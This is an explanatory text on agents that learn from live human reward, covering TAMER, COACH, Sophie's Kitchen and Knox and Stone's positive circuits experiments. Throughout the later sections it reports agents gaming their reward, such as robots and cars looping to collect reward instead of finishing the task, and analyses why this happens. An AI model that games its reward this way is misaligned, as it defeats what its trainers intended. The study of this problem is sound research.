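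The robot keeps moving between the two positions, and the harder the trainer tries to correct it, the more valuable the mistake becomes. Setting $\gamma = 0$ does not help, because stepping away from the door still earns +1 and stepping towards it earns nothing.

A trainer who encourages every next step causes a different error. Each +1 goes to the step before the one the trainer means, so steps in either direction earn 1. Only the step through the door earns nothing, because it ends the episode and leaves no next step to encourage. So at $s = 1$, even a myopic robot would prefer to step back.

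Crediting each signal to the next action would solve the problem for both of these trainers. But the original corridor trainer, who gives +1 for a good step just taken, would be misunderstood whenever the robot changed direction. No fixed time shift works for someone who sends both advice and evaluations, as many people in Sophie's Kitchen did. Most of them still succeeded, probably because enough of their rewards were evaluations and because they stopped sending signals that did not seem to work.

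### A separate channel for guidance

One remedy is to give trainers a second control. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), which brings these studies together, describes a version of the game in which trainers gave feedback by dragging with the left mouse button and guidance by right-clicking an object. Feedback still changed the action values, while guidance limited the robot's next choice to actions involving that object and did not count as reward.

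Eleven people trained the robot with the guidance channel, and 17 trained it with feedback alone. With guidance, the robot needed 49% fewer trials and 55% fewer actions to learn the task, and it had 38% fewer failures. It also spent more time in states that mattered for baking a cake. The groups were small, but the gains were large, even though the trainers had no special training in using guidance.

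Part of the gain must come from the extra information in a right click, however the trainer would otherwise have used the reward signal. The kitchen has up to seven possible actions at each moment, so knowing which object to use rules out much of the search. The experiment therefore shows that guidance is useful, but it does not show how much harm came from mistaking guidance for reward in the original game.

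Guidance helps most when the robot is uncertain which action to take, but a trainer cannot see its action values. Thomaz made the robot look at the objects it might act on before it acted. If several actions had equally high values, it looked from one object to another. Trainers who could see this gave more guidance when the robot had many options and less when it had few.

If a robot shows what it is about to do, people can also evaluate the action in advance. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of people scolding a child or a dog that is clearly about to do something wrong. The paper adapts TAMER to accept such feedback on a humanoid robot called Nexi, so that the robot can learn to avoid a serious accident before one happens.

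### Undoing the last action

Positive and negative feedback also differ in how much they imply about the next action. Thomaz argues that positive feedback means only that the last action was good. Negative feedback can mean that the last action was bad, but also that the agent is now in a bad situation and should try to correct it.

Ordinary Q-learning uses only the first part of this message. If the corridor robot steps from $s = 3$ to $s = 4$ and receives −0.5, the value of stepping away at $s = 3$ falls. But the robot is now at $s = 4$, where its estimates have not changed, so it may step away again and seem to the trainer to have ignored the punishment. Thomaz and Breazeal thought this might be one reason their trainers gave fewer negative rewards than positive ones.

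Thomaz therefore added an undo response. When the robot received a reward below −0.25, it updated its action values as usual and then reversed its last action if it could. For example, it turned right after turning left, and put an object down after picking it up. Using one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl, had no opposite action, so the robot chose its next action normally. In the corridor, the undo response would make the robot step back towards the door immediately.

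In an online experiment with 97 people, Thomaz compared this version with the original:

| Average per training session | Original | With undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% |
| Failures before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | 40% |
| Actions before the first success | 208.86 | 164.93 | 21% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | 13% |
| Total actions | 255.68 | 224.20 | 12% |

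The drop in total actions was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but the other differences were significant in one-sided tests. The reduction in failures matters most for a physical robot, which may not survive many mistakes. Failures may have fallen because the robot moved away from trouble sooner, because its visible response led people to give better feedback, or both. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the trainers saw the robot's reactions throughout.

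Sometimes the right response to "no" is to continue the task rather than reverse the last action. Thomaz also worked with a physical robot, Leonardo, which learned to switch buttons on and off. If its teacher said "no" or "not quite" after an attempt, Leonardo treated the task as incomplete and waited for the teacher to lead it through the remaining steps. Undoing its work would have lost the part it had done correctly. Both robots treated negative feedback as advice, but an agent that can only reverse its actions, or only continue, will sometimes misinterpret that feedback.

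### Corrective advice for continuous actions

When an action is a quantity, such as a speed or an angle, a trainer can give advice by saying "more" or "less". Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar developed this idea in 2015 as COACH, short for COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, a different method with the same acronym, learns from positive and negative evaluations.

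Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, set out the original algorithm. For each dimension of the action, the trainer's signal $h$ is +1 for more, −1 for less, or 0 for no correction. The designer chooses a maximum step size $e$. The agent keeps two functions of the state, both weighted sums of the same features $f(s)$: its policy, $\pi(s) = f(s)^{\top}\theta$, and a prediction of the trainer's corrections, $H(s) = f(s)^{\top}\psi$. After each correction it makes two updates:

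$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \beta\,(h - H(s))\,f(s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + |H(s)|\,h\,e\,f(s)$$

The prediction $H$ controls the size of the change to the policy. Several corrections in the same direction suggest that the action is far from what the trainer wants, so $|H|$ grows and the steps become larger. If the corrections alternate in direction, the action is probably close, and the steps become smaller.

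Suppose the corridor robot can choose its speed and has a single feature that is always 1, so $\theta$ is the speed. It starts at 0.2 metres per second, with $e = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $H = 0$. The trainer wants it to go faster and says "more" three times. $H$ rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the speed rises to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.625. This is slightly too fast, so the trainer says "less". $H$ falls to about −0.06, and the speed drops by only about 0.01. A second "less" would bring $H$ to −0.53 and reduce the speed by a further 0.11.

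An agent learning from evaluations would have to try different speeds and compare the trainer's reactions to find out that faster was better. With corrective advice, each signal gives the direction of improvement. The trainer only needs to know whether the current speed is too high or too low, not what the ideal speed is. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues contrast this with imitation methods in which a teacher must supply the best action for each state the agent visits.

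The algorithm has no reward function and does not estimate future reward, so the robot cannot learn to pace back and forth to collect more signals. Silence is a problem for agents that count it as a reward of 0, but here it means $h = 0$, which leaves the policy unchanged, so a trainer can stop giving advice once the behaviour is right.

The drawback is that the trainer has to understand the action well enough to say which way it should change. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues met this problem when they wanted people to teach a small two-wheeled robot to drive along a road. The robot's controls set the speed of each wheel separately, which made it hard to tell which wheel should turn faster when the robot drifted off course. They added software that let the trainer correct the robot's forward speed and turning speed, and that converted these into wheel speeds.

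## Human feedback as a judgement to predict

TAMER needs only a trainer who can tell whether an action was good, while corrective advice needs one who knows which way the action should change. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's judgement of each action it could take, then chooses the one it predicts the trainer will rate highest, without adding up future reward.

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) justifies this design by assuming that a trainer who approves or disapproves of an action has already considered its long-term effects. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) illustrates the point with checkers. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent may receive no reward until the game ends, and must then work out which of its many moves deserve credit. A human trainer may immediately punish a move that loses no pieces but will lead to trouble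 later. Because the trainer has already looked ahead, the agent does not need to.

The design also assumes that the only delay in a signal is the time a person takes to judge an action and press a key. The agent can then look for the signal's cause in the last second or so instead of its whole history. Under these assumptions, each signal labels a recent state and action, so the agent can use supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples).

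With the original corridor trainer, the robot learns to predict +1 for a step towards the door and −0.5 for a step away. It walks straight out because the first prediction is higher at every position. It never adds predictions together, so the positive total from pacing back and forth doesn't affect its choice.

TAMER does worse with the trainer who gives +1 only when the robot goes through the door. The robot learns to predict 1 for that last step, but its other predictions stay at 0. Four steps away, it therefore has no reason to prefer either direction and wanders until it happens to reach the door. Q-learning solved this problem by passing the reward back to earlier steps. TAMER is better suited to a trainer who comments on each step.

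### The algorithm

Knox and Stone write the trainer's feedback as an unknown function $H(s,a)$, and the agent's estimate of it as $\hat{H}(s,a)$. At each time step, the agent goes through the following loop:

1. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the previous step, to get a number $h$.
2. If $h$ is not 0, it compares $h$ with its prediction for the action it has just taken, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
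3. It observes the new state $s$.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction, $a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$.

The model can be any supervised learner that accepts new examples one at a time. In their first experiments, Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features, $\hat{H}(s,a) = w^{\top} f(s,a)$, with the update

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,h - w^{\top} f(s,a)\,\big]\,f(s,a),$$

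where $\alpha$ is again a learning rate.

The features let the agent apply feedback to situations it has never seen. In the video game Tetris, the player stacks falling four-block shapes and clears rows by filling them. Knox and Stone's agent described each possible placement by how it would change the board, such as the column heights and the number of covered holes. Suppose all the weights are 0, $\alpha = 0.1$, and the trainer gives −1 to a placement that adds one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows. The weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for height becomes −0.2. On a different board, the agent now predicts −0.1 for a placement that adds a hole without raising the tallest column and 0 for one that does neither, so it chooses the second.

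The agent behaves correctly as long as its predictions rank the actions in each state in the right order, even if they do not match the trainer's numbers. When Knox and colleagues tried to predict feedback from the state alone, the agent showed no appreciable learning. Their explanation is that the trainer would then have to get a very large number of states into the right order, whereas with a model of states and actions, the trainer only has to make the best action in each state score highest.

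### Silence and exploration

An agent that counts silence as a reward of 0 can lose what it has learned when a satisfied trainer stops responding. TAMER avoids this by skipping the update when the trainer gives no feedback ($h = 0$). Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may be inattentive or already satisfied with the agent's behavior.

However, some trainers deliberately reward good steps and stay silent after bad ones. If the model generalises between actions, praise for one can raise the prediction for another, and the trainer's silence never lowers it. The algorithm in Knox and Stone's 2014 maze experiments handled silence differently. It gave every step a starting label of 0 and added any feedback it credited to that step, so steps that the trainer ignored entered the training data as zeros.

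TAMER agents normally choose the action with the highest prediction. Most reinforcement learning agents also take some random actions, because otherwise they might never discover a better one. In TAMER, the trainer's disapproval leads the agent to try other actions. Suppose both of the corridor robot's predictions at $s = 3$ are 0, and it happens to step away from the door. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a signal of −0.5 lowers the prediction for that step to −0.1. The prediction for stepping towards the door is still 0, which is now the higher of the two, so the robot tries that step the next time it is at $s = 3$.

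This works only if the trainer punishes actions that are not good enough. A trainer who praises a mediocre action early on may never see a better one, because the agent keeps repeating what earned the praise. Knox and Stone acknowledge that an agent needs another way to explore when the trainer is unaware of an action or does not know its value. They offered a partial remedy in their instructions to Tetris trainers, suggesting more punishment and less reward until the desired action appeared, and then heavy reward for that action.

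### Which action a signal refers to

When a Tetris agent takes more than a second to place each piece, the trainer has time to judge one placement before the next. In faster tasks, the agent may take several actions before the trainer's signal arrives, so TAMER divides the credit among recent steps according to how likely the trainer was to be judging each one.

Let $f_d(x)$ be the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds between an action and the response to it. Counting backwards from the signal, step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before it and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, with $t_0 = 0$. Its credit is

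$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f_d(x)\,dx.$$

In a task with steps of 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then $1/0.4 = 2.5$ per second inside that range and 0 outside it. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the credit is as follows:

| Step before the signal | Time before the signal | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit |
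|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0–0.15 s | none | 0 |
| Second | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, sums the results, and uses the sum in place of $f(s,a)$ in the update. Suppose a car accelerated to the right in the fourth- and third-to-last steps and to the left in the last two, and the model has only one feature for each direction. The weighted sums are 0.75 for right and 0.25 for left. If both weights start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a signal of +1 raises the weight for right to 0.075 and the weight for left to 0.025.

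If the trainer was praising the switch to the left in the second step, three quarters of the credit has gone to the wrong action. Such errors should tend to cancel out over many signals, because different actions will come before and after the one the trainer means. A trainer who always took a full second to respond would cause a more serious problem, since the agent would consistently credit later actions.

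In a paper earlier in 2009, Knox and colleagues had proposed modelling the delay with a gamma distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then tails off slowly. This shape resembled the distribution of response times that the psychologist William Hockley had measured when people searched a display and pressed a button. Knox and colleagues also suggested measuring each trainer's response times before training.

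The credit rule assigns feedback only to past actions, even when the trainer means it as advice about what to do next. Thomaz and Breazeal had already found trainers giving such advice in Sophie's Kitchen. Knox and Stone tried to prevent it by telling trainers not to give feedback on a move until it was complete, or on an action they expected but had not yet seen.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained the Tetris agent, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. They practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. The board was 10 squares wide and 20 high, and the agent chose where each piece should land, as in other research on Tetris. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for agents that learned without a trainer:

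| Method | Average lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Noisy cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines per game. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further.

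Some of the better methods used the same kind of model as TAMER, so a lack of suitable features did not cause its low performance ceiling. Knox and Stone offered two other explanations. The fixed learning rate, with an update after every signal, may have kept the weights from settling on good values. Alternatively, a weighted sum of the features may be able to represent excellent play but not the pattern of a person's feedback. A method that searches directly for good play only has to rank placements well, while TAMER's model is also trained to reproduce the trainer's scores.

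Mountain Car, a standard test for reinforcement learning, has simpler states but much more frequent actions. A car in a valley between two steep hills has an engine too weak to climb straight out, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. About every 0.15 seconds, it accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither. It loses one point per time step, so a faster climb scores higher.

Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with agents that learned from the programmed score using Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. They tuned one Sarsa agent for the highest score over its first three episodes and another for the highest score over 20.

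On average, TAMER agents consistently beat the Sarsa agent tuned for three episodes. They also beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Their total score over the whole run was better than either Sarsa agent's. Agents with the five best trainers consistently outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

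The comparison counts only the episodes in the experiment, which favours both methods in different ways. It leaves out the fifty or more rounds of trial and error that Knox and Stone used to tune each Sarsa agent. TAMER, meanwhile, had help from people who already knew how to do the task. Trainers from the field of artificial intelligence were instructed to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal strategy.

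The trainers' preparation also limits the evidence for TAMER's central assumption. The experiments show that people can give useful labels for individual actions when they know the task and are told to judge completed behaviour, but not that people give such labels naturally. Neither experiment compared TAMER with an agent that learned from human reward but planned further ahead.

### A physical robot

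In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal tested whether the same algorithm could learn different behaviours when only the feedback changed. Their robot, Nexi, could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Its state consisted of the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could move around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote, with one button for +1 and another for −1.

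To predict the feedback for an action, the robot averaged the feedback it had received for that action in the most similar past situations. The number of situations grew with the square root of the number of examples, so with 30 examples it used five. Averaging reduced the effect of a single mistaken button press. The robot also moved the values from less similar situations closer to 0, so that a few early punishments would not make it avoid an action everywhere.

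Knox, who had designed the algorithm, was the only trainer. He taught the robot five behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop just in front of it | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Stop about two feet from the object | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 |
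| Magnetic control | Move as if the object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 |

The first behaviour took the longest to teach, but it was not necessarily the hardest, because Knox taught the other four after another half day of practice, using a training strategy that seemed to work better and an alarm that fixed a fault in the set-up.

Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the trainer and the robot had different information about what was happening. The robot located the object through cameras. If the object moved out of their range, the robot kept acting on its last known position, and Knox would punish a turn that was correct for that position. An alarm sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. The robot also took a moment to visibly start each new action after choosing it, so feedback could be applied to the wrong step. Knox and his co-workers made each action last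 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see and judge it.

The information a trainer sees about the agent can also affect how much feedback the trainer gives. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents with one of three displays. The first was the usual game screen. The second added a graph of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, based on how far the current board was from boards that had already received feedback. The third added a graph of the agent's performance in past and current games.

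Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback. The performance graph improved play. The uncertainty graph produced the most feedback, but those agents played worse than agents trained with the usual screen. Li and colleagues concluded that people work on whatever measure they can see, so trainers with the uncertainty graph tried to reduce uncertainty, which was not the same as teaching the agent to play Tetris well. More feedback does not help a method that treats each signal as a considered judgement if the trainer has started judging something else.

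### Is the model a reward function?

Because TAMER is myopic, $\hat{H}$ can serve as either a reward function or an action value. Knox and Stone published instructions for turning a Sarsa agent into a TAMER agent. The main changes are to set $\gamma$ to 0, replace the programmed reward with the human signal, skip the update when the trainer is silent, and always choose the action with the highest value. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on training agents with live feedback, describes TAMER as treating human input as a one-step reward, which is mathematically correct.

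Yet Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that $H$ is not an exact replacement for the reward function of a Markov decision process. A reinforcement learning algorithm could use it as one, but this would add unnecessary computation, because $H$ already defines a policy of taking, in each state, the action that the trainer rates highest.

The extra computation can also change the result. Suppose one corridor trainer gives +1 for a step towards the door and −0.5 for a step away, while a stricter trainer gives +1 and −2. Both rank the actions in the same order, so TAMER learns the same policy from both. With the first trainer, an agent that adds up rewards with $\gamma = 1$ gains $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ each time it steps back and then forward, so it paces forever. With the stricter trainer, it loses 1 each time, so it walks out. Yet the difference between −0.5 and −2 may only reflect how hard each person presses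 the key. When Knox and Stone later tested longer horizons, many agents did avoid the goal.

Knox and colleagues gave two technical reasons for keeping human feedback out of the reward function. The reward in a Markov decision process depends on the current state and action, but a person's feedback arrives late and may refer to an earlier state and action. The reward function also has to stay fixed, and they doubted that a trainer's standards would. They also objected to adding human feedback to a programmed reward, because the sum mixes a judgement that already takes the future into account with a reward that does not. Knox and Stone later had more success by letting the model of human feedback influence the choice of action directly.

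If the trainer's scores are judgements, the agent can use them to compare actions in the same state, but the sum of scores from different states may not be meaningful.

### What the agent cannot learn

TAMER's simplicity makes more work for the trainer. Knox and Stone (2014) wrote that the trainer has to micromanage the agent, because the model can represent a policy but not the goal behind it. To teach a robot a route through a building, the trainer has to indicate the right turn at every corner, unless the model can generalise from one corner to another. An agent that plans ahead could, in principle, be trained with a reward only for arriving.

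The missing goal matters most when circumstances change. Suppose somebody locks the door in the corridor but opens another at the far end. The TAMER robot still predicts +1 for each step towards the locked door, so it walks there and pushes against it until the trainer intervenes. An agent with a map of the corridor and a reward function that gave −1 for each step until it left could work out that it should turn round. Knox and Stone add that an agent that learns goals may need less training and may find a better way to reach the goal than the trainer knows.

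TAMER can outperform its trainer in some tasks, since judging an action is often easier than performing it. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which combined the method with a deep neural network, reported an agent that beat its trainers at an Atari bowling game after seven minutes of training. But the trainer must be able to recognise good behaviour. If a checkers trainer thinks a losing move is strong, TAMER learns to play it, and losing the game does not correct the model.

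The trainer's feedback does not reflect consequences that the trainer cannot see. Suppose the corridor robot sets off an alarm in another building each time it goes through the door. The trainer keeps rewarding it for leaving. If the trainer hears about the alarm an hour later and presses the punishment key, the software applies the punishment to whatever the robot was doing a fraction of a second before the key press. If the alarm instead triggered a programmed penalty, the value function could at least carry that penalty back to earlier actions. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work.

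### Changing standards

Knox and Stone suspected from the start that a trainer's feedback changes as the agent improves. Knox and colleagues gave the example of teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the trainer rewards the dog for approaching the wall. Once the dog does this reliably, the trainer saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, and then for touching it higher up. They conjectured that people naturally reward improvement rather than absolute quality. As evidence they cited the decline in feedback to Cobot, though users would also have given less feedback if they were satisfied.

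TAMER used models that give more weight to recent feedback, so that predictions follow the trainer's changing standards, but this works only for actions the agent still takes. Suppose the corridor robot can walk or crawl to the door, and early praise has left a prediction of 1 for walking and 0.5 for crawling. The robot now always walks, and the trainer, who has come to expect this, gives signals of only +0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the prediction for walking falls to 0.6 and then to 0.4. The prediction for crawling is still 0.5, so the robot starts to crawl. The trainer can correct this with a punishment, but the robot got worse because it received fainter praise for doing the right thing. If the trainer had given no feedback, the prediction for walking would have stayed at 1.

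In Tetris, Knox and Stone reported that TAMER did not unlearn what it had been taught, unlike most of the other methods that fitted a value function. However, this result came from training by one of the two researchers, since most of the other trainers stopped once the agent played well enough. MacGlashan and colleagues later saw TAMER lose learned behaviour on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Pref-GUIDE* handles changes in a trainer's standards by converting scores into preferences between behaviours that the trainer saw close together in time, so the agent never has to compare an early score with a much later one.

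## Why agents that maximise human reward can avoid the goal

An agent that plans ahead could in principle learn the goal that TAMER misses. But if it maximises the sum of future human reward, it may collect more by never reaching the goal. Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in 2012, and over the next three years they worked out when it occurs and how far a designer can avoid it.

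### Pacing in front of the door

Suppose the corridor robot is one step from the door, with the original trainer's rewards of +1 and −0.5. Leaving at once earns it 1. If the robot steps back, returns and then leaves, it earns

$$-0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2.$$

This is more than 1 when $\gamma^2 + \gamma - 1.5 > 0$, which holds for any $\gamma$ above $(-1+\sqrt{7})/2 \approx 0.82$. After the detour the robot is back where it started and faces the same choice, so it steps back again. The value of pacing forever satisfies $V = -0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2 V$, which gives $V = (\gamma - 0.5)/(1 - \gamma^2)$:

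| Discount factor | Value of leaving now | Value of pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

The incentive to step back is strongest near the door. If a robot $k$ steps away would otherwise walk straight out, taking one step back changes its return by $\gamma^k(1+\gamma) - 1.5$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot loses 0.11 by stepping back from three steps away but gains 0.21 by doing so from one step away. It therefore walks almost all the way to the door before turning round, and until then it looks as if it has learned the task.

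A bigger reward for leaving helps only a little. If the trainer gives 5 for the last step instead of 1, the threshold for $\gamma$ rises from 0.82 to about 0.95. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that final reward would have to exceed 24.6, and at $\gamma = 1$ no finite reward is enough.

The robot's behaviour changes if the door leads back to the starting place and the rewards continue without a break. A robot that always walks towards the door then earns 1 on every step, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Stepping back once reduces this to $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.5$. Going through the door is now the better choice at every discount factor below 1.

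Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a continuing task raises the value of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy stays the same. In an episode of $N$ steps, it adds $c(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$, which grows with $N$, so generous rewards give the agent a reason to prolong the episode. If the corridor trainer gave 0 and −1.5 instead of +1 and −0.5, the gap between good and bad steps would be the same, but the robot would gain nothing by pacing.

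### The circling bicycle

Programmers had already run into such loops when they wrote reward functions by hand. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal. A corridor trainer who gave +1 for a step towards the door and 0 for a step away would create the same kind of loop.

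Adding rewards for progress to a task's own reward is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ must be

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

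If the final state has a potential of 0, the extra reward totals $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever route the agent takes, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward of a different form will change the best policy in at least one task.

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the door, $\Phi(s) = -s$. At $\gamma = 1$ the condition then requires +1 for a step towards the door and −1 for a step away, so the trainer's −0.5 is too mild. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the required rewards depend on the position, and a trainer with two buttons will not produce them by instinct. From $s = 1$, the reward must be −0.8 for stepping back, +1.1 for the return step and +1 for leaving. The detour is then worth $-0.8 + 0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1$, the same as leaving at once.

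Even a trainer whose rewards met the condition of Ng and colleagues would not have taught the robot to leave. Potential-based rewards are safe because they favour no policy over any other, so a separate task reward has to determine which policy is best. When the trainer's signals are the only reward, they have to define the task as well. The condition explains why loops appear, but it does not give trainers a rule they could follow.

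### How generous trainers are

Whether the problem matters in practice depends on the rewards people give. Knox and Stone found from the records of three experiments that trainers are generous. In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of all reward signals were positive. In the first quarter of training, when the robot generally performed worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals.

The other records came from 27 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them on Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave mostly positive reward.

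Knox and Stone also noticed that designers had been using unusually low discount factors for human reward. With a programmed reward function, values below 0.9 are rare. Their comparison included the agents already described, a robot that Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues trained by voice, one that León and colleagues taught by imitation and feedback, and Suay and Chernova's study of human guidance. Some papers did not give the discount factor, so Knox and Stone wrote to the researchers to ask.

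| Agent | Kind of task | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | both | 0 |
| Cobot | continuing | 0.7 |
| Sophie's Kitchen | episodic | 0.75 |
| Suay and Chernova | continuing | 0.75 |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues | episodic | 0.9 |
| León and colleagues | continuing | 0.9 |
| Prosthetic arm (Pilarski and colleagues) | continuing | 0.99 |

The prosthetic arm fits this pattern despite its discount factor of 0.99, because its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and counted for $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ of its face value. Nobody had pointed out the pattern before. The positive circuits problem offers a reason for it, at least in episodic tasks. The corridor robot would leave at a discount factor of 0.75 and pace at 0.9, although the threshold depends on the trainer and the task.

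### Raising the discount factor

To test the explanation, Knox and Stone froze the 19 models of human reward that TAMER had learned from the Mountain Car trainers. A separate reinforcement learning agent then used each model as its reward function and trained for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode ended at the top of the hill or after 400 time steps, and the researchers measured performance over the last 500 episodes.

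At $\gamma = 1$, the car never reached the top with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible result. The same happened with 18 of them at $\gamma = 0.99$. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models at $\gamma = 1$, and each was driving the car round a circuit. Many agents had climbed the hill well early in training, before they learned that staying in the valley brought more reward.

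However, these people had trained agents that maximised only the immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for an agent that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in the maze with the frog. They assigned 42 online workers to agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. During training, each agent planned with its current model of the trainer's reward. Training stopped when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

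Success fell steadily as the discount factor $\gamma$ rose. Significantly fewer agents reached the water five times at $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03) and $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006) than at $\gamma = 0$. The difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ was not significant. The groups had only 7 to 10 trainers each, so the general trend is more reliable than any single comparison.

The balance of reward and punishment fits the explanation well. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did, although one would expect failing agents to receive more punishment. The highest ratio at which an agent still succeeded also fell as the discount factor rose.

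Knox and Stone then searched each trainer's final reward model for loops through the maze with a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created such a loop. The seven trainers who did not create one all gave less than 0.63 units of positive reward for each unit of negative reward.

Some trainers seem to have adapted. Everyone in the $\gamma = 0$ group gave mostly positive reward, while most people in the $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 1$ groups gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the $\gamma = 0.9$ group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But trainers also have more to punish when an agent keeps going the wrong way, so part of the difference between groups may have come from trainers applying the same standards to worse behaviour.

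A designer could guarantee that the frog leaves by counting every signal as negative, so that each extra step lowers its total reward. Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every way of ending the episode is a success. If the corridor had a hole in the floor closer than the door, a frog that received only punishment would learn to jump into the hole.

### A task that does not end

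In 2013, Knox and Stone tried the other remedy and made the maze a continuing task, so the frog went straight back to the start each time it reached the water. The maze looked the same to the trainer as before.

They called the agent's algorithm VI-TAMER, after value iteration, a standard planning method. TAMER's model supplies a predicted reward $\hat{H}(s,a)$ for every state and action. The agent also has a map of the maze, which gives the transition function $T$. About 40 times per move, it goes through all 30 cells and updates the value of each:

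$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest value in the bracket. Because the maze is so small, the agent's behaviour stays close to optimal for the current reward model, with a lag of at most a few moves. If it performs badly, the main cause must therefore be what it is maximising.

The experiment kept data from 107 trainers. At discount factors below 1, the agents now performed about equally well. The success rate was highest at $\gamma = 0.99$, where 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps. Only 12 of 23 did at $\gamma = 1$, which suits continuing tasks badly because the sum of future rewards has no limit. Agents with generous trainers no longer did worse, and at discount factors of 0.9 and below they tended to do better. Knox and Stone describe the group at 0.99 as the first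 successful case of an agent learning from human reward while looking far ahead.

If performance was the same at 0 and at 0.99, a designer might as well use the simpler myopic agent. Knox and Stone looked for advantages of planning that ordinary training would not reveal. They took only the agents that had learned the task and tested them in two new situations:

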